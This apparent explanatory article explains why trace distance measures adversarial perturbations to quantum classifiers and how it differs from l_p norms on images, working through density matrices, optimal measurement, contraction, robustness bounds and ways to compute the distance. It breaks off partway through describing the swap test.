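# Trace distance as the measure of adversarial perturbations to quantum classifiers, and how it differs from l_p norms on classical data

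## Background: quantum classifiers, adversarial examples and l_p norms

A quantum classifier is a procedure run on a quantum computer that takes a quantum state and returns a label. Like classical neural networks, quantum classifiers can make mistakes when someone deliberately alters the input slightly. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example, and they need a way to measure the size of the alteration. For images and other classical data, they usually use an l_p norm, a formula for the size of a list of numbers. For quantum states, they usually use trace distance, which measures how well the best possible measurement can tell two states apart, or a related quantity called fidelity.

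### Qubits and density matrices

An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1. A quantum bit, or qubit, has a state of the form a|0⟩ + b|1⟩, where |0⟩ is the column vector (1, 0), |1⟩ is the column vector (0, 1), and a and b are complex numbers with |a|² + |b|² = 1. This bracket notation comes from the physicist Paul Dirac and also works for non-quantum systems; Watrous (2025), in *Understanding Quantum Information and Computation*, introduces it with coin tosses. Row vectors use the opposite bracket, as in ⟨1|, so |0⟩⟨1| is a column times a row, which is a 2×2 matrix. For n qubits, the state vector has N = 2^n entries.

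A state that a single vector describes is a pure state. The equal superposition |+⟩ = (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2 is an example. Now suppose a faulty source emits |0⟩ half the time and |1⟩ the other half, and nobody records which. Its output is a mixed state, a probabilistic mixture of vectors. The density matrix covers both cases. Guan, Fang and Ying (2020), in *Robustness Verification of Quantum Classifiers*, write it as ρ = Σ p_k |ψ_k⟩⟨ψ_k|, where p_k is the probability of the vector |ψ_k⟩. With a semicolon between rows, the examples so far are:

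- the state |0⟩: (1, 0; 0, 0)
- the state |+⟩: (0.5, 0.5; 0.5, 0.5)
- the faulty source: (0.5, 0; 0, 0.5)

Every density matrix has trace one (its diagonal entries sum to 1) and is positive semidefinite (it has no negative eigenvalues). The diagonal entries are the probabilities of reading 0 and 1. The density matrices of |+⟩ and the faulty source have the same diagonal and differ only in their off-diagonal entries. The overall sign of a state vector has no physical meaning, and −|+⟩ has the same density matrix as |+⟩ because the two minus signs cancel.

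### Measurement and channels

We can get information about a density matrix ρ only by measuring the state it describes. A measurement is represented by a set of positive operators M_c, one for each possible outcome c, that sum to the identity. Outcome c occurs with probability Tr(M_c ρ), the trace of the matrix product.

How different two states look depends on the measurement. The measurement with operators (1, 0; 0, 0) and (0, 0; 0, 1), whose outcomes are 0 and 1, cannot distinguish |+⟩ from the faulty source, because both give each outcome half the time. The measurement with operators (0.5, 0.5; 0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5; −0.5, 0.5), whose outcomes are called "plus" and "minus", distinguishes them much better, because |+⟩ always gives "plus" while the faulty source still gives each outcome half the time.

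A quantum channel is any physically allowed transformation of states. Circuits and noise are both channels. A simple noisy channel flips the sign of b with probability p and otherwise leaves the qubit unchanged. This multiplies the off-diagonal entries of the density matrix by 1 − 2p. The channel turns |+⟩ into (0.5, 0.4; 0.4, 0.5) at p = 0.1 and into the output of the faulty source at p = 0.5.

### What a quantum classifier is

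*Verifying Adversarial Robustness in Quantum Machine Learning* (Guan and Ying, 2026) defines a quantum classifier as a channel E followed by a measurement with one operator M_c per label. The predicted label is the c with the largest probability Tr[M_c E(ρ)], where ρ is the input state. Training adjusts the circuit inside the channel until the classifier labels known examples correctly.

We can build a toy classifier from the pieces above, with the sign-flip noise at p = 0.1 as the channel and a measurement with outcomes "plus" and "minus". For the input |+⟩, these outcomes have probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 respectively, so the label is "plus".

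One run of this classifier yields a single outcome, not the probability 0.9, and it changes the state, so a second measurement on the same qubit would not probe the original input. Estimating the probabilities accurately therefore requires many copies of the state, as Guan and colleagues note. These must be made by repeating the preparation, because an unknown quantum state cannot be duplicated. With M copies, the observed frequency of an outcome of probability p typically differs from p by about √(p(1 − p)/M). A hundred copies are plenty when the leading label has probability 0.9, since the error is then about 0.03. If two labels have probabilities 0.52 and 0.48, the error with a hundred copies is about 0.05, which is larger than the gap between them, and it takes roughly ten thousand copies to identify the more likely label with confidence.

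### Quantum inputs and encoded inputs

Some inputs are quantum from the start. A standard task is to sort ground states, the lowest-energy states of a many-particle system, by phase of matter. *Hybrid Quantum-Classical Neural Networks for Recognizing Quantum Phases* (2026) treats ground states of the surface code, a lattice of qubits best known from quantum error correction, in a magnetic field. A quantum processor prepares the states, an adjustable circuit acts on them, and a classical neural network sorts the measured bit strings. The classifier works on the state directly, which avoids the many measurements needed to record the state as classical data. *Hybrid quantum-classical neural network for sample-efficient recognition of topological phases* (2026) treats phases that lack a local order parameter, meaning that no quantity measured at one spot identifies the phase.

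Other inputs begin as classical data, which the classifier must first encode in a quantum state, for example by turning each pixel of an image into the rotation angle of one qubit. *Towards quantum enhanced adversarial robustness in machine learning* (West, Tsang and colleagues, 2023) describes the typical design as encoding, adjustable gates and measurement. An attacker can change either the classical data or the encoded state, and *Quantum Adversarial Machine Learning* (Razavi-Far, Meymani and colleagues, 2026) counts both as input-level attacks. Anyone who sets a limit on the attacker has to specify which of these it applies to, because a small change to the pixels is not necessarily a small change to the state.

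### Adversarial examples on classical data

Li and Deng (2021), in *Recent advances for quantum classifiers*, use a common illustration of an adversarial example. A classifier correctly labels a picture of a dog. An attacker then adds a carefully designed pattern too faint to notice, and the label changes from "dog" to "cat". Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, credit Szegedy and colleagues with discovering adversarial examples in image classifiers.

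Let x be an input with correct label y, δ the change made to it, and ε the perturbation budget, which is the largest change the attacker may make. The altered input x + δ is an adversarial example if the size of δ is at most ε and the classifier gives x + δ a label other than y. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a mathematical treatment of deep learning, makes the norm and the radius ε part of the definition. Calling a classifier robust therefore requires stating the norm and the value of ε.

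The pattern of a perturbation matters far more than its strength. West and colleagues plot a neural network's accuracy on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, under random and targeted changes with the same limit per pixel. The random changes do little harm, but the targeted ones make the network fail. The simplest targeted attack, the fast gradient sign method, calculates how the classifier's loss (its error on this input) changes with each pixel, then moves every pixel by ε in the direction that increases the loss.

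A rough calculation shows how changes too small to see can together have a large effect on the loss. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. Suppose the loss has a slope of 0.01 in each number, and the attacker may change each by 8/255, or about 0.031. If every change raises the loss, the total rise is about 3,072 × 0.031 × 0.01, which is nearly 1. If the signs of the changes are random, their effects mostly cancel, and the typical total effect is smaller by a factor of √3,072, or about 55.

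### Three norms on one small image

For a list of changes v_1, …, v_d, the l_p norm is (|v_1|^p + … + |v_d|^p)^(1/p). With p = 1 it is the sum of the absolute changes. With p = 2 it is Euclidean length. As p grows the largest entry dominates, and l_∞ is simply the largest single change. (Some work also uses l_0, the number of changed pixels, which is not strictly a norm.)

Take a grey image of four pixels, with brightness between 0 and 1, and alter it in three ways:

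| Change | l_1 | l_2 | l_∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pixel by 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| One pixel by 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| One pixel by 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

In a four-pixel image, changing every pixel by 0.1 is half as large as changing one pixel by 0.2 in l_∞, equally large in l_2, and twice as large in l_1. The choice of norm therefore affects which attacks a given size limit allows.

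Even after that choice, perturbations within the same budget can differ greatly. The same l_1 total can come from large changes to a few pixels or small changes to many, and both can fool the classifier. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, kept the l_1 budget of several attacks fixed and added a cap on the change to any one coordinate (one colour value of one pixel). Across 18 combinations of attack, ordinarily trained model and dataset, caps of at most 32/255 preserved a median 97 percent of the attacks' success, while the median peak change fell by 80 percent.

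### Why the norms became standard, and how well they stand in for the eye

An adversarial example is supposed to look like the original. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, explain that defining this similarity rigorously would require a formal account of human perception, which nobody has. Researchers instead commonly require the perturbation to have a small l_p norm, because two images that are close enough in such a norm do look alike. These norms are also convenient. Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, note that they are easy to evaluate and require no knowledge of the task, and that a perturbation larger than the allowed size ε is easy to bring back within the limit. For l_∞, this means clipping each pixel's change to the range from −ε to ε.

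Carlini and Wagner used l_p norms while conceding that no distance matches human judgement perfectly. The mismatch turned out to be large. Two images can look alike to people despite a large l_p distance, or look different despite a small one.

A change that people barely notice can have a large l_p norm. Shifting a thin white line on a black background sideways by one pixel gives a change with an l_∞ norm of 1, the maximum. *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018) gives figures for two slightly shifted or rotated colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels. The l_2 distance is at least 15.83 out of a possible 55.43, and the l_∞ distance is at least 0.87 out of 1, both far above the usual limits on adversarial perturbations. Such changes can still fool classifiers. When Engstrom and colleagues searched over rotations of up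 to 30 degrees combined with shifts of about a tenth of the image, the accuracy of standard classifiers fell from 99 to 26 percent on MNIST, from 93 to 3 percent on CIFAR10 (small photographs in ten classes) and from 76 to 31 percent on ImageNet (larger photographs in a thousand classes).

Conversely, changes within budget can alter what a person sees. Sharif and colleagues changed about 4 percent of the pixels in images of digits, an amount comparable to earlier attacks, and chose the pixels to mislead people. Participants then named the right digit only 3 percent of the time. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, showed that two different digits can be closer in l_0, l_1 or l_2 than a digit is to a noisy copy of itself, and preferred l_∞ partly for that reason. But l_∞ has the same problem. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits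 via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, attacked their best CIFAR10 model within the customary l_∞ budget of 8/255 and showed people the images that fooled it. From this small study, they estimated that about 10 percent of attacked images no longer fit their original label, so a classifier would have to disagree with human judgment to score perfectly on that benchmark.

*Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) replaces the l_p norm with LPIPS, a distance closer to human perception that compares a neural network's internal responses to two images. This helps, but Muthukumar and colleagues note that distances built from neural networks are themselves vulnerable to adversarial attack. As of October 2026, Shirian and colleagues still describe norm-bounded evaluation as the typical practice.

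Robustness in a norm does not ensure human-like judgement either. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) took four ImageNet classifiers trained to withstand l_∞ changes of 4/255, generated images on which two of them confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each classifier matched people about half the time. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because exactly one of the two disagreeing classifiers matches any given person, which forces the average to 50 percent. Stronger evidence comes from 17 other robust classifiers that were not used to make the images. They agreed with participants 67.3 percent of the time on average, while participants agreed with one another 81.3 percent of the time.

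### From images to states

*Trustworthy Quantum Machine Learning* (2025), a roadmap for the field, holds that l_p budgets "map naturally" to budgets in fidelity or trace distance. They do have the same form, since each has a centre, a radius and a distance. The justification for l_p budgets is harder to carry over. An l_p budget on images is a poor proxy for the changes a person would overlook, but nobody can look at the ground state of a lattice of qubits, only measure it.

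Treating the state vector as a list of numbers and measuring a perturbation to it by the l_2 norm does not work either. The vectors |+⟩ and −|+⟩ describe the same physical state, but they are a distance of 2 apart, the maximum for two vectors of length 1. Guan and colleagues said in 2020 that they did not know which distance was the better choice for quantum noise, and adopted fidelity because engineers and experimenters commonly use it.

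## What trace distance measures, and why it suits quantum states

The minus sign that distinguishes −|+⟩ from |+⟩ is an example of a global phase, a factor e^{iθ} of absolute value 1 that multiplies every entry of the vector. Watrous explains that no measurement can detect a global phase, because outcome probabilities are absolute squares of amplitudes, which the factor doesn't change. Applying a circuit before measuring doesn't reveal it either, because the circuit's output is multiplied by the same factor.

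Changing the sign of only one entry does change the state. The state |−⟩ = (|0⟩ − |1⟩)/√2 differs from |+⟩ by a relative phase, and the measurement with outcomes "plus" and "minus" distinguishes the two every time. The vectors i|+⟩ and |−⟩ are both at l_2 distance √2 from |+⟩, even though i|+⟩ is the same state as |+⟩ and |−⟩ is as different from it as a state can be.

Choosing the global phase that brings the two vectors closest together repairs the l_2 norm for pure states, but a mixed state has no single vector to compare. Comparing lists of vectors and their probabilities doesn't work either, because different lists can give the same state. For example, an equal mixture of horizontally and vertically polarised photons has the same density matrix as an equal mixture of left- and right-polarised ones, so no measurement can tell the two sources apart better than chance (Fuchs and van de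 Graaf, 1998, *Cryptographic Distinguishability Measures for Quantum Mechanical States*). A distance between states should therefore depend only on their density matrices.

Many matrix norms are still candidates, and Fuchs and van de Graaf narrow the choice with a physical argument. We can tell two states apart only by measuring them, and the outcomes are random, so a useful distance should reflect how well those outcomes distinguish the states. They were writing for cryptographers, who want to know how much an eavesdropper can learn. The same requirement makes sense for adversarial examples, where it concerns how much an altered input could reveal to someone checking it or to the classifier.

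### The definition

The trace distance between ρ and σ is

T(ρ,σ) = ½‖ρ − σ‖₁ = ½(|λ_1| + … + |λ_N|),

where λ_1, …, λ_N are the eigenvalues of the matrix ρ − σ, and ‖·‖₁ is the trace norm. The factor ½ makes T run from 0 to 1. Some authors leave it out. Liao, Convy and colleagues (2021), in *Robust in Practice*, state their results in the trace norm itself, which runs from 0 to 2, so their distances need halving before anyone compares them with values of T.

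The trace distance between |0⟩ and |+⟩ is T = 0.707. Subtracting the density matrix of |+⟩ from that of |0⟩ gives (0.5, −0.5; −0.5, −0.5), which has eigenvalues 0.707 and −0.707, and T is half the sum of their absolute values. For every pair of states, the eigenvalues of the difference sum to zero because both density matrices have trace one.

### The largest difference in probability

Physically, the trace distance between two quantum states ρ and σ is the largest difference that any measurement can produce between the probabilities of an outcome under the two states.

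1. Let M be the operator for one outcome of some measurement. The outcome has probability Tr(Mρ) for one state and Tr(Mσ) for the other, so the difference is Tr[M(ρ − σ)].
2. Let |v_i⟩ be the eigenvector of ρ − σ with eigenvalue λ_i. The difference in probability then equals Σ λ_i m_i, where m_i = ⟨v_i|M|v_i⟩ is the probability of the outcome when the input is |v_i⟩. Each m_i therefore lies between 0 and 1.
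3. The sum is largest when m_i is 1 for every positive eigenvalue and 0 for every negative one. Its maximum is the sum of the positive eigenvalues.
4. Since all the eigenvalues add up to zero, the positive ones have the same total size as the negative ones. Each group accounts for half the sum of absolute values, which is T.

A real measurement reaches this maximum. Its two outcomes ask whether the state lies along the eigenvectors with positive eigenvalues or along the rest.

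Measuring 0 against 1 gives outcome 0 with probability 1 for |0⟩ and 0.5 for |+⟩, a difference of 0.5. Measuring "plus" against "minus" also gives a difference of 0.5. The optimal measurement gives a difference of 0.707, although neither state then gives a certain result. It tests for the vector 0.924|0⟩ − 0.383|1⟩, which is the eigenvector of the difference between the two density matrices with eigenvalue 0.707. That outcome has probability 0.854 for |0⟩ and 0.146 for |+⟩.

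A measurement with more than two outcomes cannot do better. The lecture slides *Quantum Distance Measures* give the classical argument, which splits the outcomes into those more likely under the first distribution and those more likely under the second. The two distributions differ most in the probability of landing in the first group, and this difference equals half the sum of the absolute differences over all outcomes. The two groups form a two-outcome measurement, to which the bound T already applies.

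### Guessing which state it is

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin, prepares ρ or σ accordingly, and hands over one copy. The receiver knows what both states are and has to guess which one arrived. If the receiver guesses ρ whenever the outcome belonging to M occurs, the chance of being right is

½Tr(Mρ) + ½[1 − Tr(Mσ)] = ½ + ½Tr[M(ρ − σ)].

The last term is at most T/2, so the best possible success rate is (1 + T)/2. This is Helstrom's result, often called the Holevo–Helstrom theorem. At T = 0 the receiver can only guess, and at T = 1 the right measurement always identifies the state.

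At T = 0.1, the best guess is right 55 percent of the time. A fair coin and a coin that lands heads 60 percent of the time are equally hard to tell apart from a single toss. The same distance separates the quantum state |+⟩ from the state (0.5, 0.4; 0.4, 0.5), which |+⟩ becomes when noise flips its relative sign with probability 0.1. The best measurement for telling these two apart is "plus" against "minus", which gives "minus" a tenth of the time for the noisy state and never for the clean one.

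The figure of 55 percent assumes that both states are equally likely. The textbook chapter *Similarity and distance among states and channels* gives the best success rate as ½ + ½‖qρ − (1 − q)σ‖₁ when ρ arrives with probability q and σ with probability 1 − q. Small perturbations are even harder to catch when they are rare. If a defender expects nine clean copies of |+⟩ for every noisy one, always guessing "clean" is right 90 percent of the time, and the best measurement raises this only to 91 percent.

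The theorem also assumes a single copy, and a trace distance of 0.1 that is hard to notice on one copy is much easier to notice on a large batch. If 22 copies are either all clean or all noisy, noisy copies give at least one "minus" about 90 percent of the time, and the best guess at which they are is right about 95 percent of the time.

Fuchs and van de Graaf conclude that, among matrix norms, the trace norm appears to be uniquely significant because of this link to the probability of error. Gilchrist, Langford and Nielsen (2009), in *Distance measures to compare real and ideal quantum processes*, also find the guessing game a compelling interpretation, and they list further properties that matter for an attack budget. Trace distance obeys the triangle inequality, so two successive changes of 0.05 add up to at most 0.1. If an attacker picks at random among several altered states, each within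 0.1 of the clean one, the mixture is also within 0.1. If the attacker replaces one copy in twenty with any other state, the average state moves by at most 0.05.

### No channel can increase it

Suppose both states pass through the same channel E and someone measures what comes out. The channel and the measurement together take in a state and return an outcome, so together they amount to a measurement on the original input. But T(ρ,σ) is already the maximum over all measurements on the input, including this one. Hence

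T(E(ρ), E(σ)) ≤ T(ρ,σ).

In other words, processing two states cannot make them easier to tell apart. The name for this property is contraction.

The sign-flip noise with p = 0.1 illustrates contraction. It multiplies off-diagonal entries by 0.8, which reduces the distance between |+⟩ and |−⟩ from 1 to 0.8 and the distance between |0⟩ and |+⟩ from 0.707 to about 0.640. The distance between |0⟩ and |1⟩ stays at 1 because those states differ only on the diagonal, which this noise doesn't change. A noiseless circuit leaves every distance unchanged. Its inverse is also a channel, so if the circuit reduced a distance, the inverse would have to increase it again, which no channel can do.

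Classical neural networks, by contrast, can amplify perturbations measured in l_p norms. If each of ten layers doubles the size of a perturbation, a change of 0.001 at the input becomes a change of about 1 at the output. Adding gates to a quantum circuit cannot amplify trace distance.

### What this guarantees about a classifier

A quantum classifier is a channel followed by a measurement, so the bound applies to it directly. For every label c,

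|Tr[M_c E(ρ)] − Tr[M_c E(σ)]| ≤ T(ρ,σ).

No label's probability can change by more than the trace distance T, whatever the circuit, training method or number of qubits. *Optimal Provable Robustness of Quantum Classification via Quantum Hypothesis Testing* (Weber, Liu and colleagues, 2020) applies this inequality to the most likely label and the second most likely label.

The toy classifier from the background section gives |+⟩ the label "plus" with probability 0.9. If an attacker replaces |+⟩ with (0.5, 0.4; 0.4, 0.5), which is at trace distance T = 0.1 from |+⟩, the bound guarantees that the probability of "plus" is at least 0.8. The actual probability is 0.82, because the classifier's sign-flip noise shrinks the difference between the two states a little before the measurement.

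A much worse bound is easy to derive by accident. Liao and colleagues start with an inequality that multiplies the trace norm by the trace of the label's operator, pulled back through the circuit to the input. For a noiseless classifier that divides the space of ten-qubit states evenly between two labels, this factor is 512, which makes the bound useless. They therefore use the fact that trace distance is a maximum over measurements, which gives a bound without this factor.

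Several other distances between states also give bounds on the outcome probabilities, but the trace distance bound is exact when the classifier is unknown. For any two states, some measurement has an outcome whose probability differs between them by the full trace distance T. A classifier could use that measurement, so no smaller bound holds for all classifiers.

However, T can greatly overstate the effect on a given classifier. The state |+⟩ and the faulty source are a trace distance of T = 0.5 apart, but replacing one with the other has no effect on a classifier that only measures whether the qubit is 0 or 1.

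### Probabilities move little, but labels can still flip

The guarantee applies to probabilities, but the predicted label depends on which probability is largest, so a very small change can alter the label when the largest probabilities are nearly equal.

Suppose a classifier measures a qubit as 0 or 1 and uses the more likely result as the label. It labels the input √0.51|0⟩ + √0.49|1⟩ as 0, because the probability of measuring 0 is 51 percent. If an attacker changes the input to √0.499|0⟩ + √0.501|1⟩, the label becomes 1. The trace distance between the two inputs is only about 0.011, so even the best measurement on a single copy would correctly identify which input it was only 50.55 percent of the time.

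An input that gets probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 is much safer. The two labels tie only when the first probability falls by 0.4 and the second rises by 0.4, so no change with T below 0.4 can alter the label. In general, T must be at least half the gap between the two highest probabilities to alter the label, and certified radii start from this bound. Liao and colleagues note that a small change cannot turn a high-confidence prediction of one class into a high-confidence prediction of another.

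This affects which inputs an attacker will choose. As Liao and colleagues describe it, an attacker who wants a wrong label with the smallest perturbation looks for states close to the decision boundary, the surface where the leading labels tie. An attacker who wants to do as much damage as possible with a fixed perturbation budget can change the label of every state within that distance of the boundary, and can push the others towards it to reduce the classifier's confidence. The damage from a given budget therefore depends heavily on how many inputs lie near the boundary, which trace distance alone does not measure.

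### Trace distance as an l_1 norm

Trace distance has close relatives among the classical norms. If both density matrices are diagonal, the states are ordinary probability distributions p and q over N outcomes. The eigenvalues of the difference are then simply p_i − q_i, and

T = ½ Σ |p_i − q_i|.

This is half the l_1 distance between the two probability vectors, which statisticians call total variation distance. For p = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and q = (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), it is 0.1.

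The l_1 norm is the right one here because many small differences in probability can add up to a large one. Suppose p spreads its probability evenly over 1,000 outcomes, and q spreads it evenly over only 500 of them. Every probability differs by 0.001, so the l_∞ distance is 0.001 and the l_2 distance is about 0.03. Both are small, but T is 0.5, and you can guess which distribution a single sample came from with 75 percent accuracy by checking whether it is one of q's 500 outcomes.

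A single qubit gives a geometric picture. Any density matrix of one qubit has the form

½(1 + z, x − iy; x + iy, 1 − z),

where x, y and z are real numbers with x² + y² + z² ≤ 1. The point (x, y, z) is the state's Bloch vector, and the points together fill a ball of radius 1, the Bloch ball. Pure states lie on the surface and mixed states inside. The state |0⟩ is at the top, (0, 0, 1), and |1⟩ is at the bottom. The states |+⟩ and |−⟩ are at (1, 0, 0) and (−1, 0, 0), and the faulty source is at the centre.

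For one qubit, the trace distance T between two states is half the Euclidean distance d between their Bloch vectors. The difference between their density matrices has trace 0 and determinant −d²/4, so its eigenvalues are d/2 and −d/2, which gives T = d/2. The table applies this to the states used so far.

| Pair of states | Distance in the Bloch ball | T | Best guess from one copy |
|---|---|---|---|
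| Plus state, and the same vector times −1 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Plus state, and plus state after sign-flip noise (p = 0.1) | 0.2 | 0.1 | 55% |
| Plus state, and faulty source | 1 | 0.5 | 75% |
| Zero state, and plus state | 1.414 | 0.707 | 85% |
| Plus state, and minus state | 2 | 1 | 100% |

Channels can also be pictured using the ball. A noiseless one-qubit circuit rotates it, which leaves all distances unchanged, while sign-flip noise squeezes it towards its vertical axis. Weber and colleagues use the same picture for a one-qubit classifier, whose decision boundary is a flat disk through the centre of the ball. In their example, the clean state is |0⟩ and the attacker's state lies 60 degrees away on the surface. The straight line between them has length 1, so T is 0.5.

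States of more than one qubit don't form a simple ball, but the eigenvalue formula still works. Trace distance is half the l_1 norm of the eigenvalues of ρ − σ. Unlike the matrix entries, the eigenvalues don't depend on the basis used to write the matrix down. For |0⟩ and |+⟩, the absolute values of the four entries of the difference add up to 2. In the basis of its own eigenvectors, the same difference has entries 0.707, 0, 0 and −0.707, whose absolute values add up to 1.414. The trace distance is 0.707 in both bases.

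### The contrast with norms on pixels

An l_p norm on classical data depends on the units and axes used to record the data. Changing the pixel scale from 0–1 to 0–255 turns a change of 8/255 into a change of 8, which is harmless because every pixel uses the same scale. But in medical records with age in years and weight in kilograms, switching weight to grams makes it dominate the distance. Rotating the axes can also change the norm. If two numbers both change by 0.1, the l_∞ norm of the change is 0.1, but in axes rotated by 45 degrees the same change becomes (0.141, 0), with an l_∞ norm of 0.141. Rotation doesn't affect the l_2 norm, but a change of units does.

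A limit on how much each pixel can change also doesn't determine how much the output can change unless the model is known. If a classifier computes a weighted sum of the pixels, changing each pixel by at most ε can move that sum by up to ε times the total absolute weight, which could be negligible or enormous. A classifier that checks whether one pixel is brighter than 0.5 can go from complete certainty in one label to complete certainty in another when that pixel changes by 0.0001. The outcome probabilities of a single run of a quantum classifier cannot jump like this when the input state changes by a small trace distance, because they are linear in the density matrix.

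This does not make quantum classifiers inherently more robust than classical ones, because the guarantee gets its strength from a very demanding condition, a small trace distance. A computer reading the files can perfectly distinguish two digital images that differ by one brightness step in one pixel. If an encoding gave every possible image its own basis state, just as the two values of a bit are encoded as |0⟩ and |1⟩, those two images would be at T = 1, and the guarantee would not limit how much the classifier's output could change between them. The images are close under a pixel norm because the norm is designed to discount differences that a machine could detect but a person would overlook, whereas trace distance counts every difference that any measurement could detect.

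The guarantee also applies only once there is a quantum state. If an attacker alters pixels before the image is encoded, the encoding determines how far the state moves. Liao and colleagues treat such an attack as effectively classical, since the attacker never acts directly on the quantum state.

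## Computing trace distance

An l_p distance can be computed in one pass over the data, which for two colour images of 32 by 32 pixels means comparing 3,072 pairs of numbers. Computing the trace distance between two quantum states may take only a single inner product, or it may be infeasible on any computer. The difficulty depends on how mixed the states are, and on whether we know their vectors or density matrices or only have copies of the states.

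### Pure states

For two pure states |ψ⟩ and |φ⟩, the fidelity is the squared overlap F = |⟨ψ|φ⟩|², and

T = √(1 − F).

The difference |ψ⟩⟨ψ| − |φ⟩⟨φ| acts only within the plane that the two vectors span, so it has at most two nonzero eigenvalues. These sum to zero, so they are λ and −λ, and T = λ. Their squares sum to the trace of the squared difference, which is 2 − 2F. Hence 2λ² = 2 − 2F, which gives T = √(1 − F).

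The overlap between |0⟩ and |+⟩ is 1/√2, so F = 0.5 and T = 0.707, which matches the eigenvalue calculation in the previous section.

When two pure states are close, T is much larger than the infidelity 1 − F. An infidelity of 0.01 gives T = 0.1, and 0.0001 gives T = 0.01.

Computing the inner product takes one pass over the vectors, much like computing an l_p norm, but the vectors double in length with each added qubit. At 20 qubits, each vector has about a million entries and takes up 17 megabytes, which any laptop can handle.

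### Known density matrices

For mixed states, the general method is to subtract one density matrix from the other, find the eigenvalues of the difference, and halve the sum of their absolute values. Suppose noise mixes |0⟩ with a share p of the maximally mixed qubit state (the output of the faulty source in the background section). The resulting density matrix is (1 − p/2, 0; 0, p/2). Its difference from |0⟩ has eigenvalues p/2 and −p/2, so T = p/2. For p = 0.2, T = 0.1.

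Each additional qubit multiplies the memory this recipe needs by four and the time for a standard diagonalisation by eight. A 20-qubit density matrix has 2^40 entries, which take up about 17.6 terabytes at 16 bytes each.

There is a way around this if the states have low rank, meaning that each is a mixture of only a few vectors. Suppose ρ and σ are known mixtures of five vectors each:

1. Multiply each of the ten vectors by the square root of its probability.
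2. Write down the 10×10 matrix of their inner products.
3. Flip the sign of the five rows that belong to σ.
4. Find the eigenvalues of this small matrix. The nonzero ones are exactly the nonzero eigenvalues of ρ − σ.

For 20 qubits, this requires storing ten vectors, or about 170 megabytes, in place of 17.6 terabytes.

Work on attacks often involves a pure clean input |ψ⟩ and an altered state σ, which may be pure or mixed. *On estimating operator norm distance* (Liu, Wang and Yu, 2026) uses the fact that |ψ⟩⟨ψ| − σ then has exactly one positive eigenvalue, unless the states are identical. A second is impossible because, on vectors orthogonal to |ψ⟩, the first term vanishes and the second can only subtract. The positive eigenvalues always add up to the trace distance T, so this one eigenvalue equals T. Its eigenvector has a squared overlap of more than one half with |ψ⟩, which makes |ψ⟩ a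 good starting point for an iterative search.

### Bounds from fidelity

For mixed states, fidelity has a more complicated definition:

F(ρ,σ) = (Tr √(√ρ σ √ρ))².

If ρ is the pure state |ψ⟩, this reduces to ⟨ψ|σ|ψ⟩, the probability that σ passes a test for being |ψ⟩. The Fuchs–van de Graaf inequalities relate fidelity to trace distance:

1 − √F ≤ T ≤ √(1 − F).

The upper bound is exact when both states are pure. When only one state, |ψ⟩, is pure, the lower bound improves to 1 − F. This is because testing for |ψ⟩ gives outcome probabilities that differ by 1 − F between the two states, and T is the largest such difference any measurement can produce.

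When the clean state is pure and F = 0.9, the bounds allow T to be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.316. The noisy version of |0⟩ with p = 0.2 has the lowest value, and a pure state with the same fidelity to |0⟩ has the highest. Anyone who knows only the fidelity has to assume T = 0.316 when checking that an attack stayed within its budget.

These bounds save work when someone has already measured the fidelity or when one state is pure. For two general mixed states, the matrix square roots in the definition of fidelity take about as much computation as the trace distance.

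### Bounds from the Hilbert–Schmidt norm

The Hilbert–Schmidt norm of ρ − σ is the square root of the sum of the squared absolute values of its entries. It requires no diagonalisation. Write H for its square, Tr[(ρ − σ)²]. The standard inequality between the two norms gives T² ≤ (N/4)H, which is very weak for large N. Coles, Cerezo and Cincio (2019), in *Strong bound between trace distance and Hilbert-Schmidt distance for low-rank states*, replace the dimension with a factor that depends on rank:

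H/2 ≤ T² ≤ R·H, where R = rank(ρ)·rank(σ) / [rank(ρ) + rank(σ)].

To prove the upper bound, start with the positive eigenvalues of ρ − σ, which add up to T and number at most rank(ρ). The squares of r non-negative numbers that add up to T sum to at least T²/r, so the squares of these eigenvalues sum to at least T²/rank(ρ). By the same argument, the squares of the negative eigenvalues sum to at least T²/rank(σ). Adding the two bounds gives H ≥ T²[1/rank(ρ) + 1/rank(σ)].

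If one state is pure, R is below 1 however mixed the other is, so √H overestimates T by at most a factor of √2. But the dimension-based bound can overestimate T by a factor of more than 20 for ten qubits. For this reason, Liao and colleagues use the rank-based bound when they discuss perturbations of pure encoded states.

However, a small amount of noise can raise the rank to its maximum. If two ten-qubit pure states at T = 0.1 are each mixed with a 1 percent share of the maximally mixed state, the trace distance falls slightly to 0.099, but both ranks jump from 1 to 1,024. The rank-based bound is then useless, and even the dimension-based bound guarantees only that T is at most 2.2.

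Coles and colleagues also give bounds that replace rank with the linear entropy 1 − Tr(ρ²), which changes smoothly. One of these, T² ≤ ½(H + the linear entropies of both states), gives T ≤ 0.17 here. But the entropy terms remain even when the states are identical, so at this noise level the bound cannot fall below about 0.14. If the two pure states and the noise are known separately, contraction gives a tighter bound. The same noise acts on both states and cannot increase their trace distance, so T is at most the 0.1 calculated before the noise.

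### The swap test

On hardware there may be no vector or matrix to compute with, only copies of two unknown states. The swap test estimates their overlap directly. *Quantum fingerprinting*, the work usually cited for it, has a referee compare short quantum "fingerprints" of two inputs to check whether the inputs are equal. *Quantum interaction can superactivate cheating under parallel repetition* (2026) gives a compact derivation:

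1. Prepare one copy of |φ⟩, one copy of |ψ⟩ and an extra qubit in state |0⟩.
2. Apply a Hadamard gate to the extra qubit, which turns |0⟩ into |+⟩.
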